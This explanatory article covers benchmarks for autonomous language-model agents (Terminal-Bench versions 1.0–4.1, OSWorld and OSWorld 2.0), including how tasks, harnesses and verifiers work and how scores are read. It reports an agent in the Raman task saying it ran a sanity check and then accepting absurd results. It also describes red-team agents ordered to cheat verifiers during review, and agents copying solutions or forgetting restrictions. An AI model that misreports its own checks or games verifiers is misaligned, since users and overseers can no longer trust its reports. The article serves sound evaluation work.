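# Benchmarks for autonomous task completion by language-model agents in command-line and computer environments

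## What an autonomous agent benchmark is and how one run works

An autonomous agent benchmark is a set of computer tasks for measuring how much work a language model can finish on its own. Each task consists of a written goal, a computer set up for that goal, and a final check of whether the model met it. The model operates the computer through commands or mouse clicks and reads the results. Nobody answers its questions or corrects its mistakes. AI developers cite benchmark scores as evidence that a new model is better at real work, and safety researchers use them to judge what a model could do without supervision.

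### From chatbot to agent

An agent is a language model that acts in a loop. A program called the harness, or scaffold, picks out the command in the model's text, runs it on a real machine and sends the output back to the model, which then writes the next command. The harness also gives the model its tools, controls what input it receives and ends the run. A chatbot, by contrast, only returns text, so if someone asks it how to free up disk space, it lists commands that a person then has to run.

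The same model can serve in both roles, though early models did not always adjust. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), one agent told to write a program gave advice on the problem instead of working on it.

Testing an agent is also harder than testing a chatbot. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, notes that a single-turn test needs only a prompt, a response and a rule for grading the response. An agent changes the state of a machine over many turns, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. The agent's final message is also poor evidence of success. An agent may say it has booked a flight, but the test needs to check whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

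### One task from start to finish

Harbor's *Tutorial* contains a task small enough to follow completely. Harbor is a framework for running agents on tasks of this kind, built by the team behind Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The instruction is two sentences long: generate an SSH key pair in two named files, `~/.ssh/id_rsa` and `~/.ssh/id_rsa.pub`, and don't protect them with a password. (An SSH key pair lets a user log in to a remote machine. The private file stays with the user and the public one goes to the server.)

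The agent gets a container, which is a disposable, sealed-off computer system running inside a larger one. Here it holds a plain Ubuntu Linux with the SSH programs already installed. Each attempt by an agent at a task is a trial, and every trial starts from a fresh container, so leftovers from an earlier attempt can neither help nor hurt. The agent has 120 seconds. Before any model tries the task, the author runs a known solution through the same process to prove that the task is solvable. In this case the solution is one command:

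`ssh-keygen -t rsa -f ~/.ssh/id_rsa -N ""`

The last part sets an empty password.

When the trial begins, the harness sends the model the instruction and the current contents of the terminal. Under Terminus-2, Harbor's reference harness, the model replies with a short analysis, a plan and the commands to run. The harness types those commands into the terminal and sends back whatever appears. The cycle then repeats, with the earlier exchanges still in the model's context.

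If the agent leaves out the `-N ""`, the program stops and asks for a password. The agent has to recognize from the next screen of output that the command hasn't finished, then press Enter twice to leave the password empty, which a person would do without thinking. It might then list the directory to check that both files are there.

An agent has to decide for itself when to stop. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of desktop tasks, lets an agent end a run by choosing DONE, or FAIL if it considers the task impossible. An agent that chooses neither runs until it hits a limit on steps or time. The benchmark therefore also tests how well an agent decides when to stop. An agent that reports success without checking its files may leave a broken result that one more command would have revealed.

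Now the verifier takes over. A verifier is the program or judge that decides after a trial whether the agent did the task, and in the SSH example it is a script with three tests:

- Both files exist.
- Only the owner can read the private file, while other users can also read the public one.
- The public key begins with `ssh-rsa` and has at least two parts.

The script writes a reward of 1 if all three tests pass and 0 otherwise. In an older version of the exercise, Terminal-Bench's *Tutorial*, the harness copies the tests into the container only at test time, so the agent can't read them while it works.

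The script checks only the resulting files, so any sequence of commands that produces the right ones earns a score of 1. The tests should arguably also check for a password, since the instruction forbids one, but none of the three does. An agent that protected the key with a password would therefore still pass. This is a teaching example, and a real task is supposed to be harder, but it shows that a verifier can check slightly less than the instruction requires.

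A model's output varies from run to run, so a single trial is weak evidence of its ability. Benchmark operators run each task several times and report the pass rate, the share of trials that the verifier accepts. If an agent passes 31 of 50 trials (ten tasks, five trials each), its pass rate is 62%.

### Notes, goals and tools

The model's only information about its run so far is the text that the harness shows it, and it can process only a limited amount of text at once. Developers measure this limit, called the context window, in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The SSH task would use little of the context window, but a long debugging job with thousands of lines of program output can fill it.

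When the context window fills up, the harness has to remove part of the history. The simplest agent that Kinniment and colleagues built had a window of about 32,000 tokens, and its harness dropped the earliest actions. Newer harnesses often use compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the run with a summary. Terminus-2 does this in three stages when fewer than 8,000 tokens remain free. First, the model summarizes the history. Next, in a separate call, it is given only the summary and writes questions about whatever seems to be missing. In a final call, it answers those questions using the full history. The agent then continues with the original instruction, the summary, and the questions and answers. Files on the machine are unchanged, but the agent's new context may not mention them.

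Suppose the key pair is only the first step in setting up five servers. A hundred commands later, the agent needs to know which key belongs to which server and which fixes it has already tried. If the summary omitted these details, a file of the agent's own notes may be the only place left to look. Kinniment and colleagues told the model in its prompt that it could write plans and instructions to files for later instances of itself to read. The agents were still careless with such details, and one failed to save its key pair to a file while setting up a cloud server.

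An agent must also keep track of its goal. This is easy in the SSH task, which has only a handful of requirements (two file names, a location, no password) and takes three commands. Over hundreds of commands, an agent can lose track of a requirement or pursue a slightly different goal from the one it received. In a simulated phishing attack on a student who had agreed to take part, one of the 2023 agents delegated the background research to a copy of itself and left out the student's university. The copy researched someone else with the same name, and the agent tailored its email to that person.

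The SSH container comes with `ssh-keygen` installed, although Terminal-Bench's tutorial says task authors shouldn't normally preinstall tools for the agent. Without it, the agent would have to read the error message, work out which package contains the program, and install it. Kinniment and colleagues saw one agent adapt when the command `killall` was missing by finding another way to stop a process. Another agent, asked to create a Bitcoin wallet, failed to adapt and kept trying to use `sudo`, which runs commands with administrator rights.

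A harness can take over much of this work. Anthropic has described one in which an initial agent breaks a product specification into a task list, a coding agent builds the features one at a time, and written records carry the context from one session to the next. With "minimal scaffolding", the model gets only the bare loop and perhaps a single tool, and has to plan and keep records itself. The Terminal-Bench team designed the original Terminus this way, with a terminal window as its only tool, so that the harness wouldn't favor one company's model. Some minimal harnesses help more than others, and Terminus-2, which still has only the terminal, does the compaction for the model.

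A score therefore always measures a model and a harness together, so Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmark results, reports Terminal-Bench scores for each pairing. The terminology can be confusing because both Epoch AI and Harbor often use "agent" to mean the harness alone.

### Human time, running time and steps

Readers often mix up how long a task takes a person, how long the agent runs, and how many steps the agent takes.

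For the SSH task, a person who remembers the command might need half a minute, and one who has to look it up might need five minutes. The agent's running time depends on how fast the model's host generates text, and the task limits it to two minutes. An agent could finish in one step, or take five if it inspects the environment first and checks its work afterwards.

The time horizon, a measure from the research organization METR, is the amount of human labor that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate (METR, 2026). A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and this is the most common source of confusion. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions, often writing a program in one go and looking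 up less.

A long run doesn't mean the task was hard. An agent could spend days on a thousand separate math problems that would each take a person an hour. METR would count that as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one problem at the same time.

Step counts are the least comparable of these figures because two agents with equal counts may have done very different amounts of work. In OSWorld, a step can be a single click or a short program that repeats an action in a loop. Terminus-2 lets the model send several commands in one turn.

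### Origins, 2023 to 2024

In 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, ran an early pilot, described by Kinniment and colleagues, to test whether an agent could gather resources, copy itself to new machines and adapt to obstacles. It built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude models and gave each of them twelve tasks, from finding a password in a file system to carrying out a phishing attack. People prepared the machines, reviewed risky actions, played the part of anyone the agent wrote to, and graded the results. The agents succeeded in nine of the 48 runs, and none completed any of the eight hardest tasks. Many runs ended with the agent repeating the same failed action. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from able to replicate on their own, but declined to say the same of the next generation of models. *Evaluating Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2023, described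 the testing of language models as agents as still "in its infancy".

A pilot that needs a human overseer and the live internet is hard to repeat, and two other 2023 projects addressed this. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built *WebArena*, a set of working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system that could be reset to the same state before each run. Programs checked most of the 812 tasks by inspecting the result, for instance whether an order existed. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the tasks, and people completed 78.24%. For *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from twelve Python projects and graded each fix by running the project's own tests. In the first baselines, a keyword search picked some files and the model wrote one patch without being able to run anything, so these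 were not yet agents. Claude 2 did best, resolving 1.96% of the issues, or 4.8% when given the files that needed editing. Later teams gave agents tools to work on the same kind of problem. Anthropic reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset, rose from 40% to over 80% in a single year.

OSWorld followed in April 2024 and extended the approach to a whole desktop, with 369 tasks in programs such as a browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. Its maintainers have since released a corrected version and, in June 2026, a successor, according to the *OSWorld* project site. Xie and colleagues had computer science students try the original tasks. The students succeeded on 72.36% and took a median of 112 seconds per task, while the best agent, limited to 15 steps, succeeded on 12.24%. The agents' results also varied far more by category. The best agent, built on GPT-4, solved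 20.83% of the operating-system tasks, which lean towards the command line, but only 3.58% of the office tasks. The students solved between 70% and 75% in every category.

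## Command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench tests whether an agent can finish a job by typing commands into a Linux terminal. Its tasks have the same parts as the SSH exercise but are much harder. An agent might have to compile an operating system kernel, analyze laboratory data or write a formal proof. A group led by Stanford University and the Laude Institute, a nonprofit that funds computer science research, released the first version in May 2025. The group has since built two new sets of tasks and repaired both, so a Terminal-Bench score is hard to interpret without its version number.

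The Terminal-Bench team chose the terminal for practical reasons. Language models do best with text, and a terminal is all text. A few commands can control almost anything on a machine, and a container limits the harm if an agent runs the wrong ones. Many popular agents, including Codex, Devin and OpenHands, had also been built to work through a terminal.

### Inside a task folder

Each task is a folder with four main parts: an instruction, a container definition, a reference solution and tests. The layout has changed slightly since 2025. The file names below follow the current format, which Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench* compares with the original.

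The model receives its instruction from `instruction.md`, which has to name every file and variable the tests look for. Otherwise an agent could do the work correctly but fail because it saved the result under the wrong name. In the original format, documented in Terminal-Bench's *Tasks*, an author could write several instructions for one task, such as a basic one with detailed guidance and a hard one with only the goal. The team's policy was that people should write the instructions and solutions themselves, because heavy use of a coding assistant might produce tasks that are artificially easy for the model behind it.

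The `environment` folder describes the container, including its operating system, installed programs and data files. Some tasks need several containers, such as one for a server and one from which the agent reaches it. A settings file next to the instruction sets the time limit and the hardware. Harbor's sample settings give the agent one processor, two gigabytes of memory and two minutes. Some results later turned out to depend on these limits.

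The reference solution is a script. In the original format, an author could also supply it as timed keystrokes, which are necessary for programs that take over the screen and wait for input.

Finally, the `tests` folder holds the script that grades the run. In the `create-bucket` task, for example, the script installs a library for Amazon's cloud services and uses it to check that the right storage bucket exists. Most tasks, like the SSH exercise, give a reward only if every check succeeds, so an agent that meets nine out of ten requirements gets the same score as one that does nothing. Harbor's format also permits rewards between 0 and 1. It keeps the tests separate from the container's files because some task authors had accidentally copied the answers into the machine the agent was using.

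### Three tasks from the launch

At launch, the Terminal-Bench team described three runs in detail. The easiest of the three tasks asked the agent to encrypt something with a program made for the test. The model can't have memorized this program from its training data, though it may have seen thousands of examples of common Linux commands there. The agent ran the program with the `--help` option, read how it worked and completed the task.

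In another task, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, running in Terminus (the team's own minimal harness), had to build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, from source code. The agent installed nano, a text editor that fills the terminal and responds to key combinations. Nobody had told it to use nano, and it could have edited the file with an ordinary command. It got stuck in the editor and gave up without trying another tool.

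The third task came from a laboratory. In Raman spectroscopy, a scientist shines a laser on a material and measures how the scattered light changes color. The result is a curve with peaks, and the agent had to fit two known peaks, which means finding the position, height and width that best match the data. Scientists normally plot these curves in wavenumbers (waves per centimeter), but the file listed wavelengths in nanometers. The conversion is simple if one notices the problem:

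shift in cm⁻¹ = 10,000,000 × (1/laser wavelength in nm − 1/measured wavelength in nm)

With a 532 nm green laser, for example, a peak at 1,580 cm⁻¹ would appear in such a file near 581 nm. Terminus looked for the peaks at their wavenumber positions. Fitting software returns its best match even when there is no peak, so the agent got absurd results, with negative heights and enormous widths. It said it was performing a sanity check on the results, then accepted them.

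The Raman run is the most worrying of the three for anyone who wants to leave an agent unattended. The agent produced a file that looked finished and said it had checked the contents, so a user who trusted that statement would have had no warning of a problem. In the kernel task, the failure was at least visible when the agent stopped.

### Versions 1.0 to 2.1

Version 1.0 had 80 tasks. Anthropic included it in the documentation for Claude 4 within a week of its release, and by late June 2025 an agent from the software company Warp had solved 52% of the tasks, according to Terminal-Bench's *News*.

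The team released version 2.0 in November 2025. Merrill and Shaw (2025) write in *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* that they wanted harder tasks and weren't satisfied with how well they had checked the old ones. One task, `download-youtube`, depended on YouTube's constantly changing defenses against bots. A solution that worked one day might fail the next, so a failed trial did not show that the agent was incapable. The team left this task out of the new set of 89. According to Snorkel AI, a data company that helps fund the benchmark, the team also removed the easiest tasks and tightened the specifications so that a capable enough agent could score near 100%.

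The benchmark was meant to keep the best models below 50%, but they have since passed that mark. In March 2026, Snorkel AI (2026) published an interview with Alex Shaw, one of the benchmark's creators, and reported that the best scores had risen from 40–45% at release to about 75–80%. Shaw described benchmarks of this kind as "very hill-climbable", meaning that developers can steadily raise their scores once they try to.

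Faulty tasks caused many of the remaining failures. Version 2.1, released in May 2026, repaired 28 of the 89 tasks without adding any. Terminal-Bench (2026) sorts the faults into three groups. Nine tasks relied on something on the internet that had changed since the team built them. Eight allowed too little time or computing power for at least one valid approach to finish consistently. The others had instructions that didn't match their tests. In `query-optimize`, the instruction asked for a PostgreSQL database query, but the tests checked for the output of a different system, Spark SQL, so an agent that followed the instruction would fail. Users found many of the faults, and the Chinese AI company Z.AI had already made its own corrected version of the benchmark, which contributed to 11 of the repairs.

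*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) compared 19 agents on both versions to measure the effect of these faults. Scores rose by up to 12 percentage points after the repairs. On the repaired tasks, more than a quarter of the tokens that agents had used in failed trials had gone into work that version 2.1 shows to be solvable. The ranking of the agents hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.958 between the old and new orders, where 1 would mean the same order. Version 2.0 was therefore a decent guide to which agent was better, but someone who used it to judge whether agents were still too weak for a certain kind of work would have underestimated them.

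Even after the repairs, scores were too high for the benchmark to separate the best models, a problem known as saturation. No task in 2.1 remained unsolved. On the Terminal-Bench leaderboard of July 2026, the top ten entries scored between 74.6% and 83.8%, and those in fourth to seventh place were only 1.3 points apart, with margins of error just as large. GPT-6 Astra later reached 87.4%, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, a page now marked as archived. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis lists 2.1 among its legacy tests in its methodology, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and uses 4.0 instead.

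### Harder tasks in version 3.0

Version 3.0 came out in July 2026 with 74 new tasks from seven fields. More than 100 people contributed or reviewed tasks. The benchmark still has many programming tasks, but the list on its dataset page, *Terminal-Bench 3.0* (Shaw, 2026), also includes `medical-claims-processing`, `music-harmony`, `freecad-impeller` and `heat-pump-warranty`.

The agents' output has also become more varied. A run may still end with repaired software, but it may also end with a database snapshot, a chip design, a trained machine-learning model, a musical score, a 3D model of a machine part, a proof in a proof-checking language or, for business tasks, a file of decisions. A program can check all of these without human judgment, and this requirement limits the kinds of office work the benchmark can include.

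Because a task that nobody solves may be either hard or broken, the Terminal-Bench team put each one through a long review. Human reviewers and a language model assess the author's proposal, and the finished task then faces automatic checks, agent trials and two levels of human review. Justin Bauer, a reviewer who works at Snorkel AI, describes the stages in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026):

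- A language model assesses the task against 35 criteria, including whether one could derive the tests from the instruction alone and whether the task is truly difficult or just tedious.
- The reference solution has to score 1, and an agent that does nothing has to score 0. The latter catches tests that would pass on an untouched machine.
- Strong agents attempt the task, and reviewers read the records of these runs to see whether the failures come from a lack of ability or from a fault in the task.
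- Other agents receive explicit orders to cheat. If one gets a passing grade without doing the work, the author has to close the loophole.

Bauer later checked whether the hardest tasks in the finished set were possible. Most were, but a few were impossible even though they had passed the review. In some of these, the instruction conflicted with the tests. In others, the time limit was too short for the work that the reference solution assumed.

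The new tasks separated the models. The table shows six models that ran on versions 2.1 and 3.0, with their results on version 4.0, which came out a month later. The last column comes from the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page.

| Model | 2.1 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% | 44.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% | 21.5% |
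| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% | 12.4% |
| Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% | 17.3% |

Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 looked close on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Fable 5 led by 4.9 points. On the harder tasks of Terminal-Bench 3.0, Fable 5 led by 12.7 points and passed 1.6 times as many trials as Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol, which isn't in the table, scored 34.4% on 3.0, about the same as Fable 5, and cost about 40% less to run.

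The new version separated lower-ranked models less clearly. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra were 0.3 points apart, as were Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Even a hard benchmark can separate two models only if it includes tasks that one can solve and the other can't.

Models with equal scores also worked in different ways. The Terminal-Bench team found that the two larger Claude models wrote more text and took fewer actions than Sol and Terra.

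### Version 4.0 and its numbering system

The Terminal-Bench team released version 4.0 in August 2026. They removed eight tasks and added none, leaving 66, fixed another 19, and gave every task the same eight-hour time limit. Some agents had been failing on 3.0 because they ran out of time, memory or processing power. To find fair limits, the team ran the tasks with far more resources than they needed, then chose settings that no longer affected the scores. This method grew out of an experiment on hardware. The strongest models now rarely or never run out of time.

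Fable 5's rise from 33.8% to 44.5% suggests that the old limits and faults had considerably lowered its earlier score. The size of the effect is uncertain because the set of tasks changed at the same time. Grok 4.5's decline is even harder to interpret because it also ran in a different harness on each version.

More time doesn't help a model that uses tokens inefficiently. Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its Terminal-Bench 4.0 run, about three times as many as the stronger Opus 5, and sometimes failed because it exceeded its output limit. The team didn't enable a higher limit, which it notes might have helped.

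Of the eight tasks the team removed, two had public solutions, two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems, two made models refuse to do the work, and two were saturated. The team counts a task as saturated only if every class of model in every family of the latest generation solves it in all five trials. If even the smallest new model fails once, the task stays because it still separates that model from the others.

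Removing solved tasks lowers every model's score. A model that passed a third of the trials on 3.0 would lose nearly two percentage points if two tasks it always solved were removed, even though its ability hadn't changed. If the team keeps removing solved tasks, scores will show how well a model does on the current tasks but won't track progress over the years. Scores on a static benchmark stay comparable, but only until they're all too high to be informative. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* argues that "broken and stale benchmarks are not neutral, they are poor information". That seems right for anyone choosing between this month's models, but a researcher who wants a long trend would do better to keep running one old version.

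To make the changes manageable, the team borrowed a numbering system from software. A version number has three parts, and the part that changes determines what has to happen to existing results:

- **Rerun** if the first number changes, as from 3.0.0 to 4.0.0. The agents' situation is different, for example because of new tasks, a corrected instruction or more memory, so they have to try again.
- **Regrade** if the second number changes, as from 4.0.0 to 4.1.0. Only the verifier is different, perhaps because it was too strict or because agents had found a way to trick it. The old work is still valid and needs a new grade, which is possible because the harness saves each agent's output and grades it in a separate container.
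- **Reuse** if the third number changes. The edit affects only things like documentation, and the old scores stand.

This is why the August release wasn't called 3.1. The labels can mislead readers who expect a new first number to mean a whole new benchmark. Shaw recommends that developers cite the exact version when they publish a score.

### Current version and leader

As of early December 2026, the latest version of Terminal-Bench appears to be 4.1.0, based on the command in its instructions for running the benchmark. Under the numbering rule, this version should have the same tasks as 4.0, with changes to the grading.

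On the 4.0 leaderboard that Snorkel AI publishes, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 is first with 64.8% and Sonnet 5.5 is second with 61.8%, but their margins of error, about three points each, overlap. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol tie for third at 58.2%. The newest model listed dates from September 29, so the ranking doesn't include Claude Fable 5.2, which came out on November 9 according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

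Scores have risen quickly, even without counting the newest models. Fable 5, released in June, scored 44.5% on these tasks, and Opus 5.5, released in late September, scored 20 points higher. The complete run cost about $4,700 with Opus 5.5, $3,300 with GPT-6 Astra and $600 with GPT-6.1 Sol, although the two GPT models had the same score. If scores keep rising at this rate, the rule for removing saturated tasks will soon apply to more of them.

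### Specialized suites

A general benchmark can include only a few tasks from each profession. Terminal-Bench-Science, from the Terminal-Bench team, has 70 tasks that researchers drew from their own work in fields from biology to engineering. When the benchmark was released, the best model solved 30% of the tasks. Snorkel AI now lists GPT-6 Astra at 68.1%.

RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, covers research engineering, the practical work of making machine-learning systems train faster or perform better. Human experts and agents work on the same open-ended problems, and the benchmark scores how far each improves a starting solution, which allows comparisons at different time limits. In the original results, agents scored higher than the experts when both had little time, but the experts scored higher when they had more.

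The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practicing attacks. An agent has to break into one machine, use what it finds there to reach the next, and continue until it controls its target. This tests whether an agent can complete a long series of dependent steps, since missing one password early on may block all the later steps.

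### What a pass shows about self-management

An agent that passes a task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 has worked alone for up to eight hours, found the tools it needed, decided when it was finished and left the right files behind. It must therefore have managed its own work well enough to complete the task. How much more a pass shows depends on whether the agent could have reached the same result another way.

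The agent had never seen the program used in the encryption task, so a pass is good evidence that it can learn a tool from its manual. A pass is less informative about memory, because the score is the same whether the agent kept useful notes, the harness summarized the history for it, or the whole job fitted into the context window. Only the first case is evidence that the agent can maintain its own records.

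The tests also cannot detect anything that leaves no trace in the final files. Since version 3.0, agents have had access to the open internet, with an instruction not to search for solutions to the task. The Terminal-Bench team calls this instruction "surprisingly effective", but checking whether an agent followed it requires a record of the agent's actions, since a correct file looks the same whether the agent worked out the answer or copied it. An agent might also pass after forgetting a restriction halfway through or deleting something that the tests don't examine.

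A score of 0 also doesn't show why an agent failed, so a developer has to read through the run to fix the problem. The agent that got trapped in a text editor and the one that accepted impossible Raman peaks would both receive a 0, although the first needed to change tools and the second needed to check its own numbers.

The team deliberately grades the final state. When an agent finds a shortcut during the review, the task author often rewrites the verifier to check the final state instead of the method, as Bauer explains in the Snorkel AI article. Tests of the method would penalize an agent for solving a problem in a way the author hadn't thought of. An agent could also pass them more easily by running commands that look right but produce the wrong result.

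Task authors can check an agent's progress during a long run without dictating its method. Harbor lets them divide a task into steps, each with its own instruction and tests, and suggests this for studying memory and whether an agent can build on its earlier work. If an agent passed the first step and failed the fourth, the results would at least show where things went wrong. An author could also make the fourth step depend on a detail from the first.

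## Desktop tasks in OSWorld

OSWorld gives an agent a desktop computer instead of a terminal. The agent sees screenshots and uses a virtual mouse and keyboard, so it can attempt jobs that Terminal-Bench mostly leaves out, such as filling in a web form or matching the style of someone else's slides. XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, maintains the benchmark. The lab repaired the original tasks in 2025 and released a much harder set in 2026.

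### Working through a screen

At each step, the harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model, which replies with a click, a key press or some text to type. Many models write the action as a line of Python:

`pyautogui.click(640, 412)`

This command clicks a point 640 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 412 pixels from the top. The harness then waits a few seconds for the program to react and takes the next screenshot.

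While a terminal agent can copy a file name exactly from the output above it, a desktop agent has to find the right button in a screenshot and work out its position, which researchers call grounding. It may correctly choose the Save button but click slightly too low and hit something else. When Xie and colleagues tested the first agents in 2024, the main problems were poor grounding and unfamiliarity with the programs.

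As in Terminal-Bench, the verifier checks only the final state. Each task has a configuration file that sets up the machine and specifies which files the verifier fetches and which check it runs on them. If the task is to double-space two paragraphs, the check opens the saved document and reads the line spacing.

Agents can also open a terminal on the desktop. According to Epoch AI, terminal commands and Python scripts can do much of the work in OSWorld tasks, so a high score doesn't prove that an agent is good with a mouse. Most offices use Windows and Microsoft Office, where the same job would take different steps than in OSWorld.

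### The repair of July 2025

The creators spent more than 400 hours checking the 369 original tasks before release, but users reported about 300 problems over the next 15 months. About ten people spent two months fixing them, according to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025).

Some tasks depended on live websites that had changed. Speedtest.net, for example, had removed an export function that one task needed, and other sites blocked agents as bots. Other tasks could fail before the agent did anything. In one, the agent had to paste an image at the cursor, which the setup program was supposed to put on the ninth line by pressing the down key eight times. If the word processor was still loading, the key presses were lost and the cursor ended up in the wrong place.

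In a third group, the verifier rejected good work. One task was to double-space two paragraphs, but the instruction didn't specify what to do with the empty line between them. Either choice was reasonable, but the verifier accepted only one. In another case, the creators had marked changing a code editor's background as impossible, but an agent found an extension that did it.

The repair team mostly changed the checks rather than the instructions, so that old and new scores would stay roughly comparable. XLANG Lab also began running other groups' agents itself, because some groups had been changing the tasks on their own machines to get higher scores. Faulty grading remains common in this kind of benchmark. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Qian (2026) rechecked 150 failed runs from five benchmarks and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong.

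### General models and assembled systems

The OSWorld leaderboard has three kinds of entry. A general model, such as Claude or GPT, can operate a computer as well as chat and write code. A specialized model is trained only for computer use. An agentic framework combines one or more models in a fixed workflow, often with one model planning the work and another finding the buttons.

In July 2025, systems assembled around models scored well above single models. The best system, CoACT-1, scored 60.76%, while the best general model, Claude 4 Sonnet, scored 43.9% and the specialized model UI-TARS scored 40.0%. OpenAI's o3 scored only 23.0% by itself but 56.0% as part of a system called Agent S2.5, so treating the higher score as a measure of o3 alone would greatly overestimate the model.

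General models have since caught up with the students who tried the original tasks in the 2024 study. The students scored about 72%, and GPT-5.4 scored 75% in March 2026, according to the website Future Humanism (2026). Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 83.5%. In August, *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军* (Zhao, 2026) reported 90.2% for an assembled system from a company in Zhejiang, China. Assembled systems then led general models by about 7 points, down from about 17.

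The claim that agents now beat humans on OSWorld needs qualifying. The human score comes from students who worked on the tasks before the repair, and XLANG Lab kept using it afterwards. Some of the students' failures may have come from the same faulty checks that had lowered the agents' scores. The tasks were also short, and agents that scored over 80% on them still failed most longer tasks.

### Longer workflows in OSWorld 2.0

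*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou et al., 2026) replaced OSWorld's short tasks with 108 complete pieces of work, such as applying for a visa or rebuilding a machine part from a drawing.

| | OSWorld | OSWorld 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 369 | 108 |
| Median human time | about 2 minutes | about 1.6 hours |
| Agent's tool calls per task | about 30 | 318 |
| Programs or websites per task | 1.35 | 2.44 |
| Grading | pass or fail | 27 checkpoints on average |

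The figure of 318 is an average for Claude Opus 4.7 when it took one action at a time. Other agents used more or fewer.

To avoid the problems with live websites, the benchmark uses custom-built copies of 31 sites, including an email service, a bank and a team chat. The verifier can therefore read the exact state in which the agent left each site, and the benchmark can send the agent new messages during a task, some of which change the requirements. Some tasks leave out information, and the agent can ask a simulated user, a language model given only a few facts about the task.

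About 90% of the tasks came from a small group of trained annotators, who learned the programs from tutorials and documentation. Two people then completed each task to check that it was possible. A language model judges matters that a program can't, such as whether an email is appropriate, but these judgments make up only 11.53% of the total score.

One task asks the agent to claim back the costs of a conference and a talk at Stanford. In a run that Yuan and colleagues describe, the agent read the reimbursement rules to find the account code for each type of expense, then searched an email inbox for receipts. An Airbnb receipt listed $1,846.00 for four nights, $260.61 in fees and $247.38 in taxes, and the agent had to pick out the total of $2,353.99. It compared the receipts with bank charges, found the user's employee number in an old claim and wrote a Python script to assemble three supporting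 documents.

The agent submitted the claim after 493 steps in five applications and scored 0.76 out of 1. It made mistakes with the location for a daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments. Although the agent completed most of the work, an accounts department might well have sent the claim back.

### Completed tasks and partial credit

OSWorld 2.0 has two main scores. Binary completion is the share of tasks in which the agent meets every checkpoint, and the partial score also gives credit for unfinished tasks. *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper about agents that explore new environments, gives the formulas. If *s* is the score on one task, from 0 to 1, and there are *N* tasks, then:

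partial score = 100 × (sum of all *s*) / *N*

binary completion = 100 × (number of tasks where *s* = 1) / *N*

An agent that meets three of a task's four equal checkpoints gets 75% partial credit, but the task doesn't count as completed. If it does this on ten tasks, its partial score is 75% and its binary completion is 0%. A second agent that finishes seven of the ten tasks and meets no checkpoints on the other three scores 70% on both measures. The second agent would save its user far more work, even though its partial score is lower.

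Checkpoints have different weights. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Mengqi Yuan, explains that an agent may earn a little credit for entering a name and much more for getting the most important detail right. The verifier checks only the final state and grades each checkpoint separately, so an agent that gets early steps wrong can still earn credit for later ones.

Binary completion is the better measure for someone who wants to hand over a task and not check the result, but it is very strict. An agent with a 95% chance of meeting each of 27 checkpoints, with independent errors, would complete only about a quarter of its tasks. Like Terminal-Bench's all-or-nothing grading, binary completion gives no credit for nearly completed tasks. The partial score does, so it is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a weak agent is improving.

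Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result at launch, completing 20.6% of the tasks with a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had similar partial scores, at 49.5% and 48.9%, but GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of the tasks and Opus 4.7 completed 18.2%. The partial scores don't reflect this difference in completion, which probably matters most to a user. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task attempted, or roughly $350 per task completed.

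News reports sometimes confuse the two scores. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, reported a "73% success rate" for Simular's Sai agent and concluded that agents could handle roughly three-quarters of such tasks without human help. The 73% was a partial score. According to Steel.dev, whose leaderboard collects results from many sources, Sai completed 28.25% of the tasks.

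### Results since launch

Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score, while Epoch AI charts binary completion, so the same benchmark can look nearly solved on one site and very hard on the other. The table shows the main results that Steel.dev lists, with the original leader at the bottom for comparison. "Default" means that the entry doesn't give a step limit; the leaderboard's standard limit is 500 steps.

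| Agent | Partial score | Tasks completed | Step limit | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | 500 | Modified tasks and grading |
| Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | 500 (default) | Simular's own run |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | not listed | 500 (default) | Offline tasks only |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.5% | not listed | 500 (default) | Offline tasks only |
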